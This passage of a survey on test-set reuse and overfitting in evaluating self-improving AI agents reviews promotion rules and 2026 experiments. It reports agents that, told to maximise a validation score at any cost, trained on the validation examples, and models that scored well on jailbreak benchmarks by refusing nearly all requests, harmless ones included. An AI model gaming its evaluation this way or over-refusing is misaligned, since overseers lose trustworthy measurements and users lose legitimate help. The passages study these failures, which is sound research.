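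Renggli and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the developer reuses a set until a model passes, then replaces it. Every earlier model has failed, so there are only 32 possible histories, and a set of 2,536 items is enough. This needs fewer items in total than reusing one set throughout if at most one model passes in the 32 tests, and it suits a team that accepts only rare, large improvements.

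### Why cycling through a fixed pool is not enough

The shop might instead return to its first 200 tasks after using the fifth set. If the agent keeps what it has learned, this only delays overfitting. To measure the delay with the majority-vote attack, suppose an attacker submits one random list of yes/no answers per round and remembers all the scores. The table shows the majority vote's score on the set just used, although its true accuracy is always 50%.

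| Rounds | The same 200 items | 1,000 items, cycled in sets of 200 | 200 new items every ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 50 | 66% | 57% | 57% |
| 100 | 71% | 60% | 57% |
| 250 | 81% | 66% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 79% | 57% |

Because the pool is five times as large as one set, reaching the same level of overfitting takes five times as long. With new items, the vote's score falls back to 50% each time the set is replaced, and it can gain only what ten rounds allow. Cycling would work as well as new items if the agent were reset to its original state after each set, but the shop would then lose the agent's real improvements too.

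Drawing the tasks at random each round does not change this. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) draw a sample from a fixed pool each round and return it afterwards. Their rule, TRUST, requires more evidence as the next task becomes more likely to have appeared in an earlier sample. With full samples of 200 from a pool of 1,000, the shop would have used 67% of the pool after five rounds and 89% after ten, so this correction would soon apply to almost every task.

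TRUST limits the expected share of promotions that cause an unacceptable loss. In experiments on question answering and programming, an average of 2.8% of the changes it accepted were inferior, compared with 45.6% under the rule of accepting any higher score. However, the guarantee depends on an upper limit that the user chooses for the bias from reused tasks. In the attack above, the bias grows with the number of rounds, so any fixed limit below the maximum possible bias would eventually be too low. Gao and colleagues do not offer a way to rule this out for a long search.

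### Why refresh never ends

An optimiser that receives only promotion decisions can eventually pass a fixed threshold without truly improving. Sun and colleagues prove this with an optimiser that makes a change to each candidate. The change raises the score on some tasks and lowers it on others, with no effect on average. A promotion shows that the change happened to suit the selection set. After enough promotions, the optimiser combines the promoted changes into a candidate that easily passes the test but has no true advantage.

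To prevent this, the threshold must rise with the number of candidates tested and especially with the number of promotions. The proof covers a class of threshold rules and uses graded scores, so it does not establish this for every pass/fail test. REUSE meets the condition by requiring more and more evidence. With 2,000 tasks, 8 candidates per round, and candidates whose results differ from the current version's on 10% of the tasks, the smallest detectable gain is 2.7 points in the first round and 8.9 points in round 200 after ten promotions. By then, a candidate must beat the current version on nearly all the tasks where their results differ.

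A test set also becomes outdated without any leak, because the shop's requests keep changing. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect such drift, and Wu and colleagues warn that developers must reconsider a guarantee when the distribution of tasks or the scoring changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes a method that evaluates each update on monitoring data from a recent time window. A short window follows changes quickly but contains fewer cases, so the results are noisier.

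A test set also stops being useful once an agent solves nearly all of it. If an agent solves 98% of 2,000 tasks, only 40 remain for a candidate to win. REUSE requires at least 48 wins in round 50 of the earlier example, so no candidate could pass, however good it was. Later measurements show how quickly real benchmarks reach this stage.

### When to retire a set

Before the search begins, a developer can set a limit on how many times the test set will be used. Renggli and colleagues give the required number of tasks as n = [H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²), where H is the number of pass/fail answers the set can support. Solving for H at an error level of 5% gives the following limits for tests of whether an agent's pass rate exceeds a target.

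| Tasks in the set | Answers with a tolerance of 10 points | Answers with a tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 53 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 139 | 31 |

These are worst-case limits, and a set will usually remain informative for longer. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) describe ease.ml/meter, a monitoring system that can show when a set is actually wearing out. It compares the score on an open development set with the score on a hidden set. A large difference means the development set needs to be replaced. The hidden set needs to be replaced when the system can no longer guarantee that the score on that set is close enough to the true value.

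Replacing tasks on such a signal may also require fewer new tasks than replacing them on a schedule. The evidence comes from training tasks, not selection tasks. In *A-RSI* (2026), a vision-language model averaged 61.05% accuracy with 800 new tasks added when its training logs triggered a refresh, and 60.64% with 3,200 tasks added continuously. The two plans also chose their tasks differently, so timing may not explain the whole result.

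A practical rule is to retire a selection set as soon as one of the following happens:

- The number of answers reaches the limit set in advance.
- The smallest gain the set can detect exceeds the gain the developers hope for, or the gain that is still possible.
- The optimism gap, measured with new tasks, is larger than chance would explain.
- The contents leak, or the tasks no longer resemble current use.

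The developers should then test the current agent on the new set before comparing any candidates with it. The old tasks can move to the development set, as Renggli and colleagues recommend.

Fewer and larger tests would help the shop more than a better formula. If it can write 100 new tasks a week, it could collect 400 and make one decision a month, with a new set each time. Each of the twelve decisions a year would get an error allowance of 0.42%. If the old and new versions' results differ on 40 of the 400 tasks, the new version must win at least 29 of those 40, which is a net gain of 4.5 percentage points. The shop would learn only whether the month's changes helped together, and would have to use the development set to find out which ones mattered.

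## Experiments in which gains did not carry over to sealed tests

Several experiments from 2026 give a better idea than worst-case theory of how much an ordinary search will overfit, because they ran a search on one set of tasks and scored the result on another. The loss on the second set ranged from almost none of the gain to all of it.

A gain can fail to carry over for two reasons. The optimiser may have fitted individual items, such as borderline tasks that happened to pass one week. It may also have fitted the benchmark's style, meaning features that its tasks share but tasks elsewhere lack. Suppose every simulated customer in the shop's 100 tasks gives an order number in the first message, and the agent comes to depend on it. New tasks by the same writers will reveal overfitting to items but not to style, because the new customers will give their order numbers too.

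### Many false promotions, little lost performance

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other promotion rules in their 200-round forest-cover experiment. Each change could alter at most two parts of the classification program, such as the learning algorithm or the features it used. Every rule started from the same program and ran with the same 30 random seeds. Sun and colleagues counted a promoted change as false if it did not improve performance on the sealed examples.

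The table shows six of the eight rules, with a selection set of 2,000 examples. Gains and gaps are in percentage points.

| Promotion rule | True gain | Promotions per run | Share of promotions that were false | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate of the round | 7.04 | 13.0 | 19% | 0.43 |
| Population search ("Elite") | 6.72 | 14.3 | 21% | 0.47 |
| Modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 | 6.4 | 18% | 0.06 |
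| 5% test of each candidate, similar to PACE | 6.45 | 6.4 | 2% | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0% | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0% | 0.05 |

About one in five promotions was false under the common rules, compared with none under REUSE. Yet taking the best candidate each round led to the same true gain as REUSE, so either the false promotions did little damage or later changes made up for it. The largest optimism gap, 0.47 points, was about a fifteenth of the measured gain.

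A larger selection set narrowed the gap but barely reduced false promotions. With 10,000 examples, the largest gap was 0.16 points, but the best-candidate rule made 71 false promotions in 30 runs, compared with 75 with the smaller set. Many candidates late in a search are probably almost as good as the current version, so even a small error can decide between them.

This was a mild test of reuse, because changing a learning algorithm or a list of features gives the optimiser little chance to store answers to particular selection examples. REUSE's advantage here was that it reached the same accuracy with 3 changes instead of 13, which matters if someone has to review each change or if every change makes the program harder to maintain.

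### A perfect score on the selection tasks

The gap is much larger when the selection set is small and the optimiser can read it. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, built an agent called RSEA around a model with frozen parameters. The agent carries a short text containing a strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures. In each generation, the model attempts some development tasks and rewrites the text based on the results. A new version replaces the best so far only if it scores strictly higher on a separate validation set. If no version does, the agent keeps the empty text it started with.

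Nguyen and colleagues tested this gate on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and heating it. They used 30 development and validation tasks in total. They also tried removing the gate and selecting versions on the same tasks the optimiser had studied.

| Agent | Selection tasks solved | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 63.6% |
| Without the gate | 100% | 66.7% |
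| With the gate | – | 67.3% |

The perfect score was almost useless for predicting performance on the sealed test, but the agent that earned it was still about 3 points better than the starting agent. It was only 0.6 points worse than the gated agent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On ALFWorld, the gate prevented a misleading score but did not produce a noticeably better agent.

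A separate validation set can be misleading too. On the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent serves customers of an online shop, the best version's validation score rose from 20% to 36%. The optimiser never studied the validation tasks, but the gain still didn't carry over to 60 test tasks, of which the best version solved 40.0% and the starting agent 41.7%. Nguyen and colleagues call their method "monotone-safe", meaning that it can't make the agent worse, but they acknowledge that this holds for the validation set and not for every test set.

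The gate helped more on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. It rejected every rewritten text, so the agent stayed close to its starting score of 0.429. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that updates an agent's notes without such a check, scored 0.136 on the same tasks. The comparison shows how much extra instructions can lower a working agent's score, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate because the two methods differ in other ways. The drop was hard to foresee, since Dynamic Cheatsheet had the best score on ALFWorld of all the methods that made one attempt per task.

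### Harness search compared with repeated attempts

A search over harnesses attempts every task many times, so it may solve more tasks through repetition alone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* by giving simpler methods the same number of attempts. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

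The search method was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which a model reads the records of a round and edits the prompt, tools and control code for all the tasks together. Wang and colleagues switched off the part of AHE that looks up harnesses other people have already tuned for the benchmark. Each method was allowed five attempts per task. The agents had to judge their own attempts in one comparison and could use the benchmark's tests in the other. The scores are averages over the three models.

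| Method | Own judgement | Benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, best one kept | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt revised repeatedly | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Harness evolved for all tasks together | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Harness adapted to each task separately | 71.8% | 75.5% |

The 82.0% figure counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passes the tests. If harness evolution is also credited for a success in any round, its score rises from 69.7% to 79.0%, which is still lower. The first column matters more for an agent in real use. The shop's agent has no test it can run during a conversation to check whether it refunded the right card, but it could make several drafts and choose one. This simple method also outperformed evolving a harness.

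To test whether evolved harnesses help with new tasks, Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for a final test. On the final 34, the average score was 63.2% with both the starting harness and the evolved one. By model, the score rose by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini.

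The experiment is better evidence that five rounds of AHE found little of use than that AHE found improvements that failed to transfer, although Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of severe overfitting. When they evolved a harness on all 89 tasks and scored it on the same tasks, the gain for a single attempt was only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. Chance alone could also hide a small improvement, because a single task counts for 2.9 points on the final test and they ran each model only twice. With GPT-5.4 mini, the starting harness scored 59.4% in one comparison and 56.9% in the other.

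A better harness may also not help much on Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues point out that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve, so they turned to games, where an agent has to learn the rules as it plays. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, they compared an agent that could only refine its play with one that could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools. The score, which measures efficiency relative to human players, rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. On five simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were smaller, with 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

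In these experiments, each harness adapted to a single game and was scored on that same game. This is a fair measure if the aim is to do well at one known task, but it does not show whether the tools an agent writes for one game would help it in another.

### Gains that carried over within the same benchmarks

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found clear gains on tasks the optimisers had not used. It had nine models improve a harness for a tenth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, over up to 20 rounds. The tasks came from five existing benchmarks covering web search, office work and general agent work. Each optimiser could read every result on 160 tasks, and the final test used the other 448.

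All nine optimisers raised the final test score from the starting harness's 29.7, with gains of 6.2 to 16.6 points. The best result, 46.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the optimiser, was close to the 47.5 scored by harnesses that human engineers built. Most of the improvement came from search tasks, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5, while the score on office tasks rose only from 38.4 to 41.6.

The starting harness helps explain both the large gains and the difference from Terminal-Bench. It gave the model a command line and a way to submit an answer, but no ready-made web tools. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own tools to search the web and clean up the pages it found. These tools are useful for any question that requires a search, including questions outside the 160 tasks.

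Huang and colleagues also chose tasks on which a better harness makes a difference. They ran 12 harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks, discarded the tasks on which better harnesses did not tend to score higher, and divided the rest at random within each level of difficulty. Choosing tasks this way makes the test more sensitive to improvements in a harness, but it probably also makes the gains larger than they would be on an ordinary sample of tasks.

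The final test could not detect overfitting to the benchmarks' style, because all 448 tasks came from the same five benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote separate instructions for the two office benchmarks. For APEX-Agents, its harness tracks evidence by file, page and spreadsheet cell, and recalculates important values. For GDPval, it makes the agent create a document, reopen it and inspect how it looks. The test cannot show whether these instructions help with office work in general or only suit the way these two benchmarks set and grade their tasks.

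A higher average can also hide a loss on some tasks. In a further run, GLM-5.2 did the tasks while Qwen3.7-Max improved the harness. The overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, even though the score on general agent tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact figures and the ranking of the optimisers are uncertain. The finding that optimisers can improve the harness is more reliable, because all nine did.

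### Fitting one benchmark's style

Two studies at Anthropic tested whether gains held on tasks from outside the source used for selection. In one, published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported on agents that searched for better ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered, where 1 means that the strong model did as well as it would have with correct labels. The best method recovered 0.97 of the gap in the search. On other tasks, it recovered 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in programming, and it brought no statistically significant gain on a production model. Luck with particular items would not explain the strong result in mathematics, so the method had real merit, but how much it helped depended on the subject and the model.

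The second study, from August 2026, varied the number of benchmarks used for selection. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct unwanted behaviour in small open-weight models, such as obeying a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document or a tool's output). The agents proposed training methods, and each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model. The agents knew the names of the selection benchmarks but never saw the test examples.

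A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. One team selected its methods on a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. Three other teams worked on jailbreaks, which are attempts to prompt a model into answering a harmful request, and each also had a single benchmark.

| Benchmark used for selection | Gap closed on that benchmark | Result on other benchmarks |
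|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | 70.9% | −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap |
| HarmBench | 69.3% | Average change within 3 points of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Average change within 3 points of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | Average change within 3 points of zero |

For jailbreaks, the second column shows the median agent's best method, and the third shows how the whole team's winning method did on three other measures.

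This looks like overfitting to style. The agents could not read the test examples, and even the median agent closed most of the gap on two of the three jailbreak benchmarks, so a few lucky items probably don't explain the gains. The prompt-injection method would probably have done nearly as well on new examples from Open Prompt Injection, so testing it on a sealed set from that benchmark would not have revealed that the gain was absent on the other two benchmarks.

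The jailbreak teams also showed that a model can score well on a benchmark of harmful requests by refusing almost everything. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. The worst model answered 6% of harmless requests, and the required minimum was 58%.

In the main experiment, each team had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean across them, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve on even one. Chen and colleagues report that the winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap for ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. In all ten cases, the top method also improved on another benchmark that the agents did not know about.

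The further benchmarks were not equally demanding. In eight cases the test used a different data set, but the tests for power seeking and privacy drew on benchmarks that were also used for selection, with unseen games for power seeking and a different regulation for privacy. Some of the selection benchmarks were also closely related to each other. For deception, all three were parts of the MASK benchmark, and the gain still carried over to a different benchmark. Variety within a single benchmark may therefore be enough for gains to carry over in some cases.

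Chen and colleagues also ran an audit in which one model invents new scenarios and converses with the model under test. They did not use this audit to select methods in the main experiment, and the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. However, the last part of the search seems to have added little. On an audit scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 8.7 for prompt injection. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. They compared only four methods per behaviour in this way, so the results cannot show where further search stops helping.

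Even a varied selection set leaves some effects unmeasured. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check on general ability missed these drops because it rejected only drops too large to be due to chance, and its samples were too small to rule out chance for drops of this size.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on the alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. This seems more encouraging than the null result on a production model in April, but the trial also used that audit to choose the training data, so it does not show how far the gain would carry over to a different test.

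### Harder tasks, other games and a different order

Developers can use several sealed sets, each less like the training tasks than the last. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SelfImprove-Bench*, where they tested three self-improvement methods on six text-based games, for a total of 18 cases. The methods were ACE, which maintains a written playbook; AHE, which Wang and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench; and the Hyperagents system.

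| Final test | Cases with a higher score |
|---|---|
| Tasks repeated from training | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks from the same game | 14 of 18 |
| Another game that calls for the same main skill | 9 of 18 |
| A game that calls for a different main skill (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

The agents nearly always improved on new tasks of the same kind, but not reliably on another game, where scores fell in seven cases and stayed the same in two. All three methods did better at Sweepmine after training on Hero, but worse at Hero after training on Sweepmine.

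Memorising individual tasks cannot explain this pattern. Agents that had memorised tasks should do best on repeated ones, yet scores on repeated tasks fell in 8 of 18 cases. The two comparisons are not quite equivalent, because an agent had often already improved before it first met a task that it later repeated. Still, the results suggest that the agents learned things about a game that did not always apply elsewhere. Xu and colleagues found that most of the changes each method kept were specific to one game. The share that applied more widely was 7.8% for AHE, 14.2% for ACE and 36.5% for Hyperagents.

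Training on varied tasks helped in one of the two games where Xu and colleagues tested it. In Combat, a Hyperagents agent that trained on a different task each time scored 1.433 on new tasks, while one that trained on the same task throughout scored 0.772. In Hero, both scored close to zero, at 0.085 and 0.100 respectively. Many of the differences in this study are small, and two of the six games had only five fixed evaluation tasks each, so the counts in the table are a rough guide.

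Gains on a benchmark can depend even on the order of its tasks. Some agents improve by writing lessons from each task into a memory that they consult for later ones. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examines two such methods with repeated runs and random task order. With the tasks shuffled, performance fell by 4.5%, where the expected result was a gain of 1.5%. The paper also reports that results varied between runs and that a self-improvement loop can amplify this variation, so a gain of 1.5% in a single run would be weak evidence.

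The paper suggests that vaguely specified tasks and environments contribute to the problem. Another possible reason is that a benchmark lists similar tasks one after another, so a lesson from one helps immediately with the next. New tasks grouped the same way would show the same gain. The shop's customers do not arrive sorted by topic, so its developers should shuffle the tasks or replay requests in the order they came in.

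### Choosing changes without task scores

An optimiser cannot adapt to scores that its search does not use. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a coding agent can improve without using evaluation scores in the search. Their method, Explore-then-Integrate, has four steps in each generation.

1. A model reads the current agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes several improvements that each address a specific weakness.
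2. It implements each proposal separately, always starting from the same version of the agent.
3. Automatic checks remove versions that do not compile, do not load or lack a required function.
4. The model compares the remaining versions, decides which changes work together, and writes them into a single new agent. This agent replaces the current one if it passes a stricter set of checks.

The checks test whether the agent runs, not how well it solves tasks. They were still essential, because performance collapsed in a trial without them.

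On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, the agent from Explore-then-Integrate improved from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two systems that used task scores to guide their search did slightly better. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system that judges an agent by the performance of its descendants, reached 88.3% and took 3.2 times as long. One task is worth 1.7 points, so each led by less than two tasks, and some of that lead may be due to selection. Without further changes, the Explore-then-Integrate agent scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot.

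The 60 tasks did not guide the search, so they come close to a sealed set, and the gain of 25.6 points cannot come from repeated selection on their scores within the run. The result could still be biased, because the underlying model's training data may have included similar problems and because researchers usually try several versions of a method before they publish one.

Ren and colleagues' result suggests that an optimiser can find many useful changes to a coding agent by reading its code. Weaknesses in a customer-service agent may be harder to find this way, because they often depend on what customers ask and on the shop's policies. The shop could still use the method and save its 100 tasks for a final measurement, which it would need because an agent can pass every automatic check on its code and still refund the wrong card.

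## Studies in which heavy reuse did little harm

For most of the 2010s, image recognition researchers compared their models on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Earlier scores influenced which designs they tried next, which in theory could, in the worst case, have made later scores almost meaningless. Several studies have since looked for this damage and found little, both in work by human researchers and in searches run by AI agents.

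### New images for old benchmarks

Models tested on CIFAR-10 sort small images into 10 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 images uploaded to the photo site Flickr at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them. They then tested a decade's worth of models on the old and new images.

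| Model | Accuracy on the old images | Accuracy on the new images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, an older network (VGG) | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking hardly changed. Each point gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. If overfitting had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because their designers had seen more results from the old test set.

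The figure of 1.7 is less impressive than it looks, because a harder test leaves more room for improvement. Between the two CIFAR-10 models in the table, errors fell by 77% on the old images and by 70% on the new ones, so most of the progress was still real.

Accuracy probably fell because the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how readily the online workers had recognised each image as an example of its class. All the labels were correct, yet average accuracy ranged from 2 points above the old score to 12 points below it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed that the method of matching new images to old ones was biased. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The stable ranking does not rule out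 that some of this remainder came from overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions. Participants submit predictions for every test item, but until the competition ends they see only their score on the public part of the test. The score on the private part decides the winner. The two parts usually come from a random split, so they are equally difficult, and comparing scores between them is cleaner than the comparison with rebuilt image sets.

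*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by plain accuracy. Public and private scores generally rose together, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores still typically differed by about a percentage point or less. Chance did not always fully explain the difference, since unusually large gaps were more common among top submissions than among teams' first attempts.

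Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. One of them had not split its data at random, one had a public test set of 90 items, two had private sets of 100 and 209 items, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues do not regard these as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap was smaller among the best submissions. They tentatively suggest that a test set of at least 10,000 examples is safe. The shop's test set has 100 tasks, which would place it among the outliers.

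### Choosing settings on the test set itself

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned on the test set to measure the harm. They trained 36,000 models in total, using eight model designs for each of five tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then compared the test score of the combination that did best on a separate validation set with the highest test score of any combination.

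| Task | Examples available for training and testing | Average extra score from choosing on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (CIFAR-10) | 60,000 | 0.1 points |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 9,594 | 0.6 points |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 4,076 | 1.3 points |
| Classifying artificial signals (MNIST-1D) | 4,000 | 1.1 points |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 2,767 | 1.8 points |

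The effect was generally larger where data were scarce, though the tasks also differ in other ways. When every design got the same unfair advantage, the best design stayed the same on all five tasks, and only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places. Giving the advantage to just one design moved it past a rival in 18 of the 40 combinations of design and task.

A stable ranking of designs is less reassuring for the shop. Most designs kept their places because their scores differed by more than the inflation, and the pairs that swapped were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart. Successive versions of an agent often differ by as little as that, so the shop could still promote many versions that are no better than the ones they replace.

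Random search also avoids adaptive dependence, because earlier results don't influence which settings it tries next. But searches that do use earlier results have not done much worse. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together over 200 iterations, with only minor gaps. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a reanalysis of several large tuning studies, found no overfitting from the choice of settings in about 60% of runs. In the rest it was usually mild, but Bertran and colleagues note that it sometimes made the chosen settings worse than simple defaults.

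### Research agents that saw only a score

Bertran and colleagues' own experiments provide the most direct evidence on AI agents. In up to several hundred rounds per data set, an agent running on Claude Opus edited a program that trains machine learning models. The eight data sets covered census records, gene activity, the sentiment of sentences, two image recognition tasks, image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot answers. After each round, the agent learned its model's score on a validation set that it could not read. This score and the score on a sealed set, which measured the true result, moved together on all eight data sets.

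Bertran and colleagues then checked whether the gains depended on details of the validation examples. Each time the agent set a new best score, they ran a reproduction test.

1. A second agent read the first agent's logs and best code, and summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. A fresh agent received the summary, the training data and some starting code, but no access to the validation set.
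3. The fresh agent trained a model, and a separate program scored it on the validation set.

A 32-token summary has little room for the quirks of thousands of examples, so a gain that depends on them should disappear when a fresh agent works from the summary. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original score or beat it. The three failures were on the image recognition tasks, where the summaries left out necessary details. Fresh agents given a blank summary did only about as well as the first agent's first successful attempt, which confirms that the summaries conveyed the later improvements. One 64-token summary contained only the name of a well-known language model and its learning rate, batch size and a few other settings.

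The 5% margin is generous, since it allows a model with 94% accuracy to lose 4.7 points, which is more than many real improvements add. The close match between validation and sealed scores is therefore better evidence than the reproduction test that overfitting was small, though that test helps explain why.

In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. On all eight data sets, it did as well on the sealed set as an agent that saw full scores, or slightly better. For the five data sets that measure accuracy, the validation and sealed scores differed by at most 1.9 points. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agent was mostly choosing between quite different strategies, so it did not need precise scores. This is a good reason to give optimisers less feedback, since the protection seems to do little harm to performance. It may do more harm late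 in a search, when the remaining improvements are small.

### Agents that could read the validation examples

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise the validation score, whatever it took, and let them open every validation example. For five of the eight data sets, they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200.

The agents soon began training their models on the validation examples. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent set a new best score, the validation score was more than 10% better than the sealed score. Fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens could not reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so this test detected every gap of more than 10%, with a false alarm rate of 9%.

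These cases were easy to catch, because a fresh agent cannot train on validation examples it does not have. The experiment does not show that the test would detect a change that gained 2 points by luck. Bertran and colleagues counted any result with a gap of 10% or less as honest, and a small loss in reproduction would fall within the 5% margin.

The shop could try a similar test on its harness. It would give a fresh agent last year's version and a short summary of later changes, then compare the rebuilt agent with the current one on the selection tasks. A large loss would suggest that the current agent relies on many instructions written for particular tasks. It could also be a false alarm, because some useful instructions are long. A customer-service agent needs the full returns policy, for example, which does not fit into 32 tokens.

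### Why the overfitting was mild

Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations for why heavy reuse did little harm. Recht and colleagues point out that researchers mostly build on models that beat the previous record and ignore the rest, which limits feedback in much the same way as Blum and Hardt's Ladder. Three others concern the models and the tasks.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) asks how long a description an expert would need to rebuild a given model if the expert knew everything discovered before the test set was created but nothing since. The description must explain any technique invented later, because that technique may have become popular by doing well on this test. If the description is short, the model cannot contain much information about the test items.

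Arora and Zhang estimate that ResNet-152, a leading ImageNet model of its time, can be described in 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they count. Its measured error on 50,000 test images was 4.5%, with five guesses allowed per image. From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that its true error is at most 7.4% using the lower bit count, or 9.5% using the higher one. These limits are useful, whereas the general worst-case theory gives practically no limit.

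The same description would offer no protection on a small test set, because 426 bits are enough to record a yes or no answer for each of the shop's 100 tasks four times over. Bertran and colleagues' formula for short summaries leads to the same conclusion. For a summary of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula's upper limit on the error is 20 points with 5,000 examples and more than 100 points with 100 examples. They describe the formula as loose, but a short summary is clearly much weaker evidence when there are few tasks.

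*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with an expected 62% if their mistakes were independent. When models are this similar, the chance make-up of the test set mostly raises or lowers their scores together, so no model gains much advantage over the others by luck. By the standard calculation, about 257,000 models chosen in advance could be tested on 50,000 images before an error of more than 1 point became likely. Taking similarity into account raises this number about fourfold. Successive versions of an agent are similar in the same way, but this offers less protection when an optimiser rewrites large parts of the agent at once.

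**Many possible answers.** When a question has 1,000 possible answers, a random guess is rarely right, so the score reveals little about the correct answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of queries needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. The paper also reports attacks on ImageNet that used a good model's predictions to narrow down the likely answers. After 5,000 queries, the best attack had inflated the score by only about 3 points.

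Many agent tasks are similar in this respect, because a random edit rarely repairs a broken program. The protection is weaker for tasks that the agent already solves about half the time. These behave more like yes/no questions, and they often determine which of two similar versions scores higher.

### Evidence from smaller test sets

Bertran and colleagues' main experiments used at least 5,000 validation examples, or 5 million tokens for language modelling. Agent benchmarks often have about 100 tasks, so chance can affect their scores far more. Results from searches with less validation data are mixed.

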